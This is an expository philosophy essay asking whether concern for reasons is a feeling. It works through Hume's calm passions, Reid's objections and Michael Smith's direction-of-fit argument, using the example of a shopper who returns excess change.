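# Whether Concern for Reasons Is Itself a Feeling: Hume's Calm Passions and Kant's Respect for the Moral Law

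## What it means to be moved by a reason, and what counts as a feeling

People often act on reasons without noticing any emotion. They pay a bill on time or point out an error in their own favour, and when asked why, they mention the bill or the error rather than a feeling. Philosophers have long disagreed about what moves people in such cases. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) held that reason alone moves nobody, and attributed these actions to passions so calm that people mistake them for reason. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that reason can move people by itself, but he described respect for the moral law, the moral motive in human beings, as a feeling that reason produces. Whether either of them was right depends a good deal on what "feeling" means.

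Suppose a shopper pays in cash and gets 20 pounds too much in change. The shopper notices outside, walks back and returns the money. The shopper feels no guilt on the way, no pity for the cashier, no worry about cameras and no satisfaction afterwards. If asked why, the shopper says the money belongs to the shop. What moved the shopper to return it?

One answer is that the shopper is moved by the fact that the money belongs to the shop. Another is that the shopper is moved by a mental state, such as a belief, a desire, or perhaps a feeling too faint to notice. These answers don't have to conflict, because they may answer different questions.

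### The shopper's reason

Hume and Kant wrote about reason as a faculty, the capacity to think and draw conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), discussion in the past sixty years has turned from the faculty to reasons in the plural, the considerations that guide or justify what people do. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action. The fact that the money belongs to the shop is a normative reason to take it back. The fact that the last bus leaves in two minutes may be a normative reason to keep walking, and what the shopper ought to do depends on how the two reasons weigh against each other. A *motivating reason* is the consideration in light of which someone acts. Here the fact about ownership is both kinds of reason. If the shopper went back only to impress a companion, that fact would still favour returning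 the money, but it would not be the shopper's motivating reason.

Mistakes widen the difference between the two. Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened, so the consideration he acts on is false and cannot favour any action. Or suppose the shopper miscounted and the change was right. The money is then the shopper's own, so its ownership gives no reason to hand it over. The shopper still acts on the consideration that it belongs to the shop, but a further fact explains the walk back, namely that the shopper believes this.

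On the American philosopher Donald Davidson's account, the shopper's reason would be, roughly, the belief together with a desire to be honest. His influential 1963 paper identified a person's reason for acting with a belief and a "pro-attitude" (roughly, a desire). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a minority of philosophers now hold that motivating reasons are mental states. One objection is that people deciding what to do seldom think about their own minds. The shopper thinks about the money and whose it is. Another is that people must be able to act for good reasons, and the things that favour returning the money are facts about the money, which no state of the shopper's mind could be. If motivating reasons are not mental states, desires and emotions can still push a person to act, but they are not the considerations on which the person acts.

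Desire and feeling may still help explain why the shopper acted. The objections settle what the shopper's reason was, but they do not explain why it moved this shopper to turn round when someone else, who knew just as well whose money it was, would have gone home with it. Something about the shopper explains the difference. One candidate is *concern for reasons*, the disposition to care whether reasons support one's actions and to act accordingly.

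A person who has this concern changes course when the reasons change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) treats this as the basic phenomenon that any theory of moral motivation must explain. People ordinarily want to do what they judge right, and their motivation shifts when they change their minds about what is right. If the shopper remembers, halfway to the till, that the shop owed a refund of exactly 20 pounds, someone who cares about reasons would stop there, while someone with a mere habit of handing back money might carry on. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a person who is simply disposed to turn on radios and sees nothing good about doing so. Such a person hardly seems to act for a reason, so concern for reasons must take more than a regular pattern of behaviour.

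### Desire, emotion and affect

On the most widely held theory of desire, the shopper plainly wanted to return the money. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) states the theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The shopper was disposed to return the money, and did. The desire need not have felt like anything, because, as Pettit explains in *Desire* (1998), an account of this sort identifies desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action.

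Critics argue that the theory counts too many things as desires. Dennis Stampe's example is a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault and, out of nerves, becomes disposed to serve that way without wanting to double-fault. Other critics think that judging something to be good can dispose a person to act without any desire, and that the theory wrongly counts the judgment as a desire. Some of them propose using pleasure to tell the two apart. On a pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to enjoy its seeming to be the case and to dislike its seeming not to be. Whether the shopper had a desire would then depend on facts the story has so far left out, such as whether the shopper would have minded finding the shop closed. T. M. Scanlon ties one kind of desire to attention. A person has this kind of desire when the thought of something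 keeps coming back in a favourable light. By that test, the shopper had a desire if the thought of returning the money kept intruding on the way to the bus.

Desires also differ in whether they are active at a given moment. The shopper's aversion to keeping other people's money may have been inactive for years, as what philosophers call a standing desire, until receiving the wrong change made it active, or occurrent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the distinction, an occurrent desire can guide behaviour without its owner noticing. Some philosophers disagree, holding that every occurrent desire is felt. If they are right, the shopper either felt something after all or had no occurrent desire.

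Emotion is a more complex notion than desire. Someone who meets a grizzly bear on a path judges it dangerous, feels awful, has a pounding heart and a dropped jaw, attends to nothing else and tends to run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) sorts theories by whether they treat the conscious feeling, the evaluation of the situation or the motivation as essential, and it gives counterexamples to all of them. The walk back to the shop involves an evaluation and certainly a motivation, but a motivational theorist might still hesitate to call the shopper's motive an emotion. In the best-developed motivational theory, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it, emotions are urge-like states of readiness that take priority over other activities, and the shopper's motive seems to have had little of that urgency.

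*Affect* is the psychologists' umbrella term for emotions, moods and similar states. According to Rust's *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* (2026), these states have valence in common, meaning that they are pleasant or unpleasant. Researchers disagree about whether someone must notice an affective state to have it. A standard textbook scheme reserves the word "feelings" for what people consciously experience and allows that emotions can occur without conscious experience. Other researchers, including Joseph LeDoux, want to keep "emotion" for cases with evidence of conscious experience, and some of them speak of "affective states" in animals, which can't report what they experience. In The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025), 13 experts discussed the problem of terminology. Some wanted a broad definition of emotion that includes animals, while others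 thought researchers from rival scientific traditions were talking past each other.

Whether affect can go unnoticed matters more here than the choice of words, and there is some evidence that it can. Winkielman and Berridge (2004), in *Unconscious emotion*, describe experiments in which stimuli that participants did not consciously perceive set off positive or negative reactions. The participants reported no feelings, yet the reactions changed their preferences and even how much of a drink they consumed. How much someone drinks is very different from whether they return money, so the experiments suggest that unnoticed affect is possible in the shopper's case but don't show that it was present.

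Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, would go further, since on his account pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all decisions. When a person imagines doing something, brain networks that assess value respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and this response becomes part of how the person represents the outcome. Carruthers thinks this can also happen unconsciously, as with the reward signals that sugar and fat send from the gut to the brain. On roughly this account, the thought of keeping the money would have seemed slightly bad to the shopper and the thought of returning it slightly better, but the difference would have been too small to register as a mood.

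### Three senses of "feeling"

When someone calls a motive a feeling, the word can mean at least three things. It can mean a *felt episode*, a conscious experience with an emotional quality, such as a pang or a glow. It can mean an *affective state*, which marks something as good or bad, for the subject or in the subject's eyes, and prepares a response, whether or not the subject notices. Or it can mean a *motivational state*, any state that disposes the subject to bring something about. The old word "passion" was often almost as broad as this last meaning, and Hume used it for desires as well as emotions.

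The shopper's motive was not a felt episode, since the story rules that out. It was a motivational state, because the shopper went back on purpose. The story does not settle whether it was also an affective state, and the shopper's own report cannot settle this either, because introspection can mislead. May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, points out that if people can mistake a calm passion for reason, they can also mistake quick, unconscious reasoning for a passion.

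Everything that anyone does on purpose involves a motivational state, so if "feeling" means any motivational state, concern for reasons is a feeling simply because it moves people. This definition leaves open what kind of state the concern is. A philosopher who thinks that the bare belief "I ought to give this back" can send a shopper back to the till can agree that the shopper was in a motivational state and add that the state was a belief. Anyone who wants to support Hume has to show something stronger, for instance that no belief or reasoning could have supplied that state by itself.

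Acting on a reason without feeling anything at the time does not show that concern for reasons could exist in someone with no capacity to feel. On Agnieszka Jaworska's account, caring about a person includes both a motive to promote their welfare and a readiness to feel glad, sorry, afraid or relieved when the occasion calls for it. Concern for reasons may likewise include a readiness to feel. A shopper who felt nothing while walking back to return an undeserved note might feel wretched a week later on finding a second one in a coat pocket and the shop closed for good.

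### Judging and being moved

*Sentimentalism* is the view that moral judgment or moral motivation depends on feelings. *Rationalism* is the view that reason alone can yield both. Each view includes a claim about judging and a claim about acting. The shopper does both, concluding that the money should go back and then returning it, but someone else might reach the same conclusion and go home without returning the money.

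Francis Hutcheson, a sentimentalist of the generation before Hume, argued separately that reason alone does not motivate people and that it does not explain moral approval. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism*, he says that the truth that a hundred happy people are more than one will not make anyone without benevolence work for the hundred, just as the truth that a hundred stones are more than one will not make a man with no wish for heaps pile them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) attributes the same two doubts to Hume, about whether reason alone can motivate as morality does and whether reasoning alone can tell people what is right.

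A person can accept one doubt and reject the other. May argues that the evidence favours rationalism about judgment, because no compelling finding shows that mere feelings are necessary or sufficient for judging an act wrong. Yet May allows that something other than cognition may be necessary for normal moral development and for motivation. If both claims are right, the shopper could reach the judgment "this should go back" by reasoning and still need something more to turn round.

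The *Humean theory of motivation* holds that every action needs a desire that no belief or reasoning could supply by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as perhaps still the dominant view, although Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and other prominent philosophers reject it. The theory does not specify which desire motivates a given action. A wish for the neighbours' good opinion could explain some moral actions, but not why people so reliably follow their moral judgments when no neighbour is looking. To explain that, a Humean needs a steadier desire, and concern for reasons is an obvious candidate.

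The word "sentiment" is also so broad that two people could agree about everything that went on in the shopper's mind and still disagree about whether a sentiment was present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it for emotions, desires, plans and even dispositions to have them. May, however, thinks that sentimentalism differs from rationalism only if it rests moral judgment on mere feeling or affect.

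These distinctions bear on an argument about autism. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, Jeanette Kennett observes that psychopaths' amorality is often explained by a lack of empathy. She adds that researchers have claimed a similar lack in autistic people, yet it is far from clear that they are amoral too. Some autistic people seem to do what is right because they see reason to do it, despite limited empathy, and Kennett takes this to favour Kant's account of moral agency over Hume's. Her argument treats limited empathy as a sign that the feelings Hume relied on are missing, but people may have feelings that do not come from empathy. If concern for reasons is itself a feeling in the sense Hume's theory needs, an autistic shopper who returns the 20 pounds because it belongs to the shop may not be a counterexample to Hume.

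## Hume's calm passions

Kennett's argument is much weaker if the shopper was moved by a passion too quiet to notice. Hume believed that such passions exist, and he gives his grounds in the second book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), where he asks what causes acts of will. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he defines the will as an inner impression that people feel when they knowingly begin a bodily movement or a new thought. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he argues that reason alone can never motivate an act of will, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will. He therefore rejects the combat between reason and passion that philosophers had long described, in which people were virtuous to the extent that reason won.

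### Why reason alone moves nobody

Hume's first premise is that people reason in two ways. They work out how ideas relate to one another, as in arithmetic, or they learn from experience what causes what.

Hume doubts anyone will claim that a calculation alone ever caused an action, because arithmetic deals with ideas while the will deals with real things. A merchant adds up an account only to learn what sum will settle the debt. Calculation therefore affects what people do only by informing their judgments about causes and effects.

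Those judgments do change what people do. The prospect of pleasure or pain makes a person desire something or want to avoid it, and that feeling spreads to whatever they find to be its causes and effects. Someone with a headache who learns that a certain tablet relieves headaches comes to want the tablet. A different conclusion would have led to a different action, but the impulse came from the headache, and the reasoning only directed it. If a person cares about neither a cause nor its effect, learning that they are connected does not move them. The shopper knows that walking back to the till will get the 20 pounds back to the shop, but on Hume's view, that knowledge moves only someone who already cares, in some way, whether the shop gets its money.

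Hume infers that if neither kind of reasoning can produce an act of will, reasoning can't prevent one either. Only an opposing impulse can hold back a passion, and anything able to supply that impulse could have produced an action by itself without the passion. So if the shopper is tempted to keep the money and resists, another passion counteracted the temptation. Hume then writes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", meaning that we use reasoning to pursue ends that it doesn't determine.

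Hume's second argument is that a passion cannot contradict reason because it represents nothing. Only a representation, such as a belief, can disagree with the facts. An angry person, Hume claims, refers to no further object any more than a thirsty or a tall one does. This is an odd claim about anger, which is usually directed at somebody, and Qu, in *Hume's (Ad Hoc?) Appeal to the Calm Passions*, thinks Hume did not mean to deny that passions are about things. Qu also observes that even if passions cannot be true or false, reason might still be able to counteract them. Whether one thing can counteract another is a causal question, and Hume thought only experience could answer such questions.

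Hume concludes from this second argument that, strictly speaking, no passion is unreasonable. People call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when it leads them to choose means that won't work, but in both cases the fault is in the judgment that accompanies the passion. If no false judgment is involved, he says, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good.

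On this account, reasoning still has a great deal of influence. Hume says that he may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but the longing stops once someone convinces him of his mistake. Likewise, a shopper who remembers that the shop owed a refund of exactly 20 pounds will lose the wish to hand the money over. Hume can explain why people change course when they correct a mistake of fact. He has more difficulty explaining a shopper who used to think that small overpayments didn't matter and now thinks that they do. No fact about the money has changed for this shopper, so Hume would have to say that the shopper's passions have changed.

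A critic can attack the argument at two points. The first is the premise that all reasoning concerns either relations of ideas or causes and effects. Anyone who thinks people also reason about what is worth doing will say that Hume left out the kind of reasoning that matters. The second is Hume's claim that desires arise from the prospect of pleasure. That prospect is a belief about the future, so a belief seems to produce a desire after all. A talk abstract, *The Passions of David Hume*, points out that elsewhere in the *Treatise* Hume allows that mere ideas can sometimes motivate. His best answer is in a later section, where he says that the mind tends towards good and away from evil "by an original instinct". The belief that something will be pleasant would then move people only because they already have this instinct. Philosophers still disagree about whether such a standing tendency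 is a desire.

### Why people mistake calm passions for reason

The argument seems to conflict with cases like the shopper's, in which people act without noticing any emotion. Hume needs to explain why these people think reason moved them.

Hume argues that people mistake some desires for reason because, without looking closely, they assume that two workings of the mind are the same if they feel the same. Reasoning, he says, hardly ever gives pleasure or uneasiness, except in the loftier kinds of philosophy and in scholastic quibbles. Some desires also "produce little emotion in the mind", and people know them more by their effects than by how they feel. When such a desire moves people, they notice no agitation, conclude that no passion was at work, and credit reason, the faculty that judges truth and falsehood.

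Hume lists two kinds of calm desire. The first consists of instincts that belong to human nature, such as benevolence, resentment, love of life and kindness to children. The second is a general appetite to good and aversion to evil, "consider'd merely as such". A few sections later, he makes explicit that good and evil here mean pleasure and pain, and explains how some instincts differ from the general appetite. The general appetite responds to the prospect of pleasure, while an instinct such as wanting one's friends to be happy comes before the pleasure, which follows when the friends do well.

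Hume includes resentment in this list of calm desires, but in the next paragraph he describes a violent resentment that makes him want to see an offender suffer. So "calm" refers to how a passion occurs on a particular occasion, and the same passion can be calm one day and violent another.

Neither kind of calm desire is plainly a concern for reasons. The general appetite to good comes closest, because it extends to every sort of good, but it responds to pleasure and pain, and the shopper was thinking about who owned the money. Calm benevolence might make someone want to spare the cashier a shortfall at the end of the day, but that isn't the shopper's reason either. To explain the shopper, Hume needs a calm passion directed at honesty, which he discusses only in the third book of the *Treatise*.

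### Calm passions can be strong

Hume denies that a passion's influence on the will depends on how much disturbance it causes, so a passion that people barely feel can still move them to act. Once a passion has become "a settled principle of action", he says, it usually stops causing noticeable agitation, because habit and its own force have made everything else give way. Repeating an action makes it easier and gives people an inclination towards it, while the feelings that first came with it fade. Someone who has been honest for 30 years may feel less about it than someone who resolved to be honest last week. Hume therefore distinguishes calm passions from weak ones, and violent passions from strong ones.

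Some invented scores illustrate the difference, though Hume proposed no such scale. Suppose the last bus is about to leave and the shopper has the following passions, each scored from 0 to 10.

| Passion | Felt disturbance | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Settled attachment to honesty | 1 | 7 |
| Alarm at missing the last bus | 8 | 5 |
| Wish to look in a shop window | 1 | 2 |

The alarm is by far the most noticeable of these passions, but the attachment to honesty is stronger, so the shopper goes back to the till. Later, the shopper would remember only the alarm about the bus, and might say that reason overcame it. Another shopper might feel exactly the same but have an attachment to honesty with a strength of only 4, and would run for the bus. Neither shopper could have told in advance, by introspection alone, which of them would go back.

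The scores can also change quickly. According to Hume, a good that produces a calm passion at a distance will produce a violent one close up. If the bus pulls in and opens its doors, the first shopper's alarm might rise to 9 for disturbance and 8 for strength. The shopper will then go home with the 20 pounds, despite being just as attached to honesty as before.

Hume calls the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones *strength of mind*. People usually mean this when they praise someone for being ruled by reason, but on Hume's account both sides of the contest are passions. He thinks nobody has enough strength of mind never to give in to a violent passion. Which side wins depends on a person's character and present mood. Hume therefore rejects the theory that people always pursue the greatest good they can see, since they often knowingly act against their own interest. He also rejects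 the theory that they always act to relieve their present uneasiness, since they often resist a violent passion for the sake of a distant aim.

Hume says that violent passions generally influence the will more than calm ones do, though calm passions can control them when supported by reflection and resolution. Anyone who wants to push a man into action will usually do better to work on his violent passions than on "what is vulgarly call'd his reason". Conflict between passions also causes agitation, which strengthens the more powerful one. The thought of duty seldom overcomes the passions opposed to it, and when it fails, it tends to intensify them. Hume thinks this is why people enjoy doing things simply because they are forbidden.

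Hume discusses a case from Greek history in which principle did win. Themistocles told the Athenians that he had a plan that would greatly benefit the city but that he had to keep secret. They told him to explain it to Aristides, whom they trusted. The plan was to burn the ships of all the other Greek states. Aristides reported that nothing could be more advantageous than the plan and nothing more unjust, and the Athenians unanimously rejected it. The historian Charles Rollin admired them for putting justice before interest. Hume found their choice less remarkable. The Athenians knew only that the plan would bring some advantage, and such a vague idea has little effect on the imagination. Had they known the details, the temptation would have been much more violent. On this explanation, their calm regard for justice prevailed over a desire for gain that was also fairly calm. Something similar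 may be true of the shopper, if 20 pounds is not much to them.

### "Reason" as the name of a passion

At the end of his discussion of the will, Hume gives the word "reason" another meaning. When people contrast reason with passion, he says, they use "reason" to mean "affections of the very same kind" as the passions, which operate more calmly and so are mistaken for conclusions of the intellect. Hume uses the word in this sense to explain moral judgment in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*. A master may feel more affection for a diligent servant than a reader of history feels for Marcus Brutus, but the master doesn't say that the servant deserves more praise. People correct for their own position by taking a general point of view, which Hume thinks depends on sympathy with those whom a person's character affects. Their feelings often don't match the corrected judgment, and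 they say that reason requires them to be impartial even when they can't bring themselves to be so. Hume says that the reason that can oppose passion is "nothing but a general calm determination of the passions".

In *A Dissertation on the Passions* (1757), a shortened reworking of the second book of the *Treatise*, Hume explicitly distinguishes two meanings of "reason". Reason in the strict sense judges truth and falsehood, and can never by itself be a motive. Reason in the popular sense is a general and calm passion that "takes a comprehensive and a distant view of its object". A man who works hard "from reason" acts from a calm desire for riches, and a man who is just "from reason" acts from a calm regard for the public good or for how he appears to himself and others. People say they avoid a distant evil from reason, but when the same evil comes close, they feel horror and call it passion.

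In a notice written in 1775, Hume disowned the *Treatise* as a juvenile work and asked readers to judge him by his later writings. Klein and Matson take this request seriously in *David Hume on Reason as a Passion*, and argue that the later works largely drop the opposition between reason and passion and treat reason as a kind of calm passion. The change was mostly in vocabulary. In the *Dissertation*, Hume still denies that reason in the strict sense can be a motive, and in a passage that Klein and Matson quote from the second *Enquiry*, he calls it "a natural abuse of terms" to attribute the decisions of calm passions to pure reason.

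Francis Hutcheson had already drawn a similar contrast. Boeker explains in *Active Powers of the Human Mind* that a Latin textbook Hutcheson wrote for students distinguishes two kinds of desire. Sensual desire, which people share with animals, drives them towards pleasure by "a kind of blind instinct", with violent emotion. Rational desire is a calm emotion in which a person consults reason and pursues what they judge to be better, all things considered. Hutcheson thought that by examining what arouses their desires, people could train themselves to make each desire as strong as its object deserved. Boeker warns that the textbook may not always give his mature views, since he never fully endorsed it. Still, Hutcheson ranked calm desire above sensual desire and called it will in the proper sense, whereas Hume thought that calm and violent passions were the same sort of thing and that a calm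 passion had no special authority.

### Acting from a sense of duty

The case in Hume's writing that most resembles the shopper's concerns a loan. In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, Hume imagines that someone has lent him money and asks for it back when it is due. He asks what motive he has to repay it. One answer is that he has a regard for justice and hates dishonesty, which is very like what the shopper says about the 20 pounds. Hume accepts this answer as satisfactory for a person brought up in civilised society.

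Hume denies that a regard for honesty could have been the original motive to honest action. He argues that when people praise an action, they are praising the motive behind it, so an action is virtuous only because of some virtuous motive. If that motive were simply a regard for the action's virtue, the explanation would be circular. Some other motive must therefore exist before anyone can care about the action's virtue. For example, people blame a father who neglects his child because his neglect shows a lack of natural affection. They assume that parents have a motive to look after their children other than a sense of duty.

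Hume looks for a similar natural motive for repaying loans and can't find one. Self-love, left to itself, leads to injustice more often than to honesty. The motive can't be concern for the public interest, because the duty remains even when the loan is secret and the public has no stake in it, and because most people who pay their debts are not thinking about anything so remote. It can't be kindness to the lender, who may be an enemy, a villain or a miser with no use for the money. He concludes that the sense of justice comes from education and human conventions. The shopper's motive would then be an acquired passion that upbringing produced and custom has since made calm. This fits the *Treatise* better than the *Dissertation*, where Hume names regard for the public good as one of the things that keep people just.

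Hume also considers someone who has no ordinary motive for doing the right thing. A man who feels no gratitude may hate himself for it and do what a grateful person would do, "from a certain sense of duty". The man hopes to acquire gratitude by practice, or at least to hide from himself that he lacks it. So Hume accepts that people can act from duty alone, but he explains this by another passion, the man's dislike of himself.

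This is less convincing as an account of the shopper, who felt no guilt and was thinking about the money, whereas the ungrateful man is thinking about his own character. Someone who hands back 20 pounds to escape self-reproach has a different motivating reason from someone who hands it back because it belongs to the shop. Hume could reply that self-reproach is only a substitute for when the usual motive is missing, and that an honest adult's usual motive is a calm attachment to honesty itself.

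### Whether calm passions are felt

Hume seems to leave no room for a passion that nobody feels. He divides the contents of the mind into impressions and ideas, and he classes the passions, like sensations of heat and pain, as impressions, which a person is aware of. Yet some of his descriptions of calm passions suggest that there is nothing to be aware of. He writes in the *Treatise* that a settled passion "commonly produces no longer any sensible agitation", and in the *Dissertation* that the calm passion people call reason moves the will "without exciting any sensible emotion". Early in Book 2 of the *Treatise*, he also allows that a passion can fade until it is almost imperceptible.

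Several interpreters have concluded that calm passions are not felt at all. According to Qu, Barry Stroud holds that people can detect calm passions only by their supposed effects, and Michael Smith reads Hume as saying that they have no felt quality. Daniel Shaw treats a calm passion as a disposition to have a certain desire when one thinks about its object.

Qu argues that Hume thought people do feel calm passions, if only faintly. Hume says that these passions produce little emotion, which is not the same as none. He thinks people confuse them with reason because "their sensations are not evidently different", which implies that both have sensations. Reasoning has a feel in Hume's system because he defines a belief as a lively idea, and people experience that liveliness. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he says that philosophers never need to suppose that passions exist and operate unperceived.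 He attributes the confusion to people who lack "a strict philosophic eye", which implies that a better observer could tell calm passions from reason. Qu compares such an observer to the two wine tasters in a story Hume adapted from *Don Quixote*, who noticed a taste of iron and leather that everyone else had missed.

The texts favour Qu. Even the phrase that best supports the other side implies that people know calm passions partly by feeling, since Hume writes that they know them *more* by their effects than by feeling. His remarks about "sensible" emotion and agitation can mean simply that calm passions do not upset anyone.

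If Qu is right, a calm passion is the faintest kind of felt episode, and Hume would say that the shopper who reports feeling nothing had not looked carefully. If calm passions are dispositions instead, the shopper's report can be accurate, but then the calm passion may be no more than a motivational state, which almost anyone can agree the shopper had. A third view, between these two, is that the passion is an affective state the shopper does not notice. Hume comes close to this view when he says that the passions are "founded on pain and pleasure", but he does not adopt it because he is committed to treating passions as perceptions.

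### Reid's objection

Thomas Reid (1710–1796), Hume's best-known Scottish critic, thought the whole doctrine rested on a misuse of words. In *The Principles of Action* (1788; put into modern English by Jonathan Bennett, 2011), Reid uses "passion" to mean an agitation of the mind, like a storm at sea. Passion changes a person's voice and face, fixes their thoughts on one object and distorts their judgment. A man who has suffered an injury may think coolly about it and about how to get compensation, and Reid calls this resentment without passion. If the man's blood then boils and he can think only of revenge, his resentment has become a passion.

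Hume, by contrast, calls everything that moves people to act a "passion" and uses "reason" only for the power of finding means to ends. Reid says these definitions make it true but uninteresting that reason serves the passions. In Reid's view, Hume has put the principle that people in every language have called reason among the passions, and has kept the name "reason" only for its least important part.

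As a complaint about words, Reid's objection does little damage to Hume, who repeatedly says that people commonly call calm passions reason and explains why they do. Boeker likewise finds Reid not very sensitive to the sophistication of Hume's account of the passions. Reid suspected that the ancient quarrel between the Aristotelians and the Stoics over the value of the passions was mostly verbal, and his quarrel with Hume may be too.

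But Reid also had an argument that doesn't depend on how words are used. Small children and animals, he says, follow whatever desire is strongest. As people grow up, they learn that some things they badly wanted weren't worth what they gave up for them, and that some unpleasant things, like nauseous medicines, turn out well. By comparing past, present and future, they form the idea of what is good for them on the whole. Only a being with reason can form this idea. Once people have it, their nature leads them to seek what is good on the whole and to regard that aim as entitled to govern their other desires. Reid therefore calls this a rational principle of action, and he says the same of the sense of duty. Calmly pursuing one's good on the whole does feel like reasoning, as Hume said, but Reid's explanation is that it involves real judgment at every step.

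Hume could accept most of this. He never denied that people need reasoning to form a long view of their lives, and Reid grants that every principle of action involves a desire for something. When Reid says that human nature leads people to seek their good as soon as they conceive of it, he could almost be describing Hume's general appetite to good. They disagree about how the idea and the desire are connected. Reid was inclined to agree with the Welsh philosopher Richard Price that a thinking being could not have the notion of good without desiring it. If so, nobody needs a further passion to be moved, because the desire comes with the understanding. Hume thinks the two are separable, and that someone can admit that one good is greater and still prefer the lesser without any failure of reason.

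Hume and Price both point to people who see what is better and do what is worse. These cases don't settle the dispute, because such people may want the better thing but want something else more. To refute Price, Hume would need a person who fully understands what is good on the whole and has no desire for it.

### The reluctant student

Qu gives a harder case for Hume's view. A student reluctantly decides to stay in and revise for a test instead of going to a party. She feels a strong desire to go to the party and none to revise. As far as she can tell, she is studying because she followed reason. Hume must say that a calm passion, perhaps a settled desire to do well, made her study. He needs some reason to say this besides the fact that his theory requires it.

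Reid had warned against this kind of reasoning. He observed that people who are fond of a hypothesis often have no evidence for it except that it explains what they introduced it to explain, and he thought such evidence least trustworthy when the subject was human action. The invented scores for the shopper have the same weakness, because the scores for strength could mostly be filled in only after seeing what the shopper did.

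Stroud tries to defend Hume by proposing that a desire may be no more than a disposition to act, as on today's most widely held theory of desire. On this definition, the student had a desire to revise, because she revised for the sake of passing. Qu objects that this makes Hume's claim trivial. If an "egg-breaker" is defined as whatever breaks eggs, someone who is told that an egg-breaker broke the eggs hasn't learned what broke them. Rationalists could accept such a trivial claim, but Hume thought he was refuting them.

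Inferring a cause from its effects can be legitimate. Qu's example is the Higgs boson, which physicists describe partly by its effect of giving other particles their mass. They also describe it in other ways, so if tiny fairies turned out to be weighing the particles down, no physicist would conclude that Higgs bosons were fairies. By the same standard, Hume may infer a calm passion from what the student does, provided that passions can also be recognised by something other than their effects.

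One such mark is the way they feel. Qu thinks that some students in this position would report a faint desire to stay in and study, while others would say they were moved by a belief. Hume thinks introspection easily goes wrong, so he can say that the second group misclassified what they felt, but a rationalist can say the same about the first group. Qu concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that experience in these cases fits the rationalist's account better.

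Qu instead defends Hume's theory on its overall merits. Everyone agrees that passions sometimes set people's ends. Hume says that they always do, while the rationalist says that sometimes reason does. Hume's theory is simpler, and it doesn't need a special faculty of practical reason, which Qu finds somewhat mysterious. It also fits one of Hume's rules for judging causes, that the same effect always comes from the same cause. Qu takes this rule to be about the deepest causes, so it can hold even though both matches and lightning start fires, because in both cases the fire comes from heat and something that burns. If a theory does well enough on these counts, its supporters may reinterpret a few awkward cases, such as the student, to fit it.

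This shows that the appeal to calm passions is not arbitrary, but not that it is right. Hume warned that the love of simplicity had caused much false reasoning in philosophy. He was arguing against the theory that all motives come from self-love, which is simpler than his own. A rationalist could also offer a deeper common cause, for instance that people act on both passion and reason because they take something to be worth doing. No rationalist will agree that practical reason is more mysterious than a passion the student can't find when she looks.

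Hume's account of how passions change gives him better evidence. Three weeks before the test, the student might plan her revision without any emotion. The night before, the same test fills her with dread, though her aim and her opinion of how much the test matters have not changed. On the rationalist's account, one kind of motive moved her at first, and another kind later replaced or joined it. On Hume's account, she had a single desire throughout, which grew violent as its object came near, as he says passions do. Reid, surprisingly, gives this some support. He admits that when people think coolly about a distant good or evil, it influences them less than reason says it should, and that they need hope and fear to give it due weight. If the student's quiet motive also weakens with distance and strengthens when she vividly pictures failing, while her judgment about the test stays the same,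 then it behaves like one of Hume's passions and not as a conclusion of reasoning should.

A rationalist can reply that the judgment alone was enough to move her in the first week and that fear strengthened her motivation in the third. Reid would say this, since he thought that passion often strengthens what reason recommends. Even if the student had a desire all along, and it rose and fell as desires do, she may have acquired it by recognising that she had good reason to study. Hume's argument rules this out only if his opening premise is correct and people cannot reason about what they have reason to do.

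## Whether acting for a reason always needs a desire

The best-known modern defence of the Humean theory of motivation does without Hume's premise about the two kinds of reasoning. The Australian philosopher Michael Smith, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), starts from what it is to act for a reason at all. Like Davidson, he uses "motivating reason" for the state of mind that explains an action, where most philosophers now mean the consideration on which the person acts. His argument has three premises:

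1. Having a motivating reason involves having a goal.
2. Having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.

It follows that nobody has a motivating reason without having a desire.

### Direction of fit

Few people would dispute the first premise. The shopper who walks back to the till is trying to get the shop its money. The other two premises rest on a contrast Elizabeth Anscombe drew in *Intention* (1957). She imagined a man going round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If butter is on the shopping list and the man comes home with margarine, he made the mistake in the shop and can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective can correct it by changing the word. Philosophers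 say the two lists have opposite *directions of fit*. A belief is like the detective's record, because it should match the world. A desire is like the shopping list, because the world has to change if the two don't match.

Smith turns this contrast into a claim about dispositions. Someone who believes that the shop has all its money tends to lose that belief on finding the extra 20 pounds in a pocket, while someone who wants the shop to have all its money tends to keep that desire and return the 20 pounds. Goals are like the desire in this respect. In *Reason and Desire* (1988), Smith concludes that no belief could be a motive, since a motive "embodies the having of a goal".

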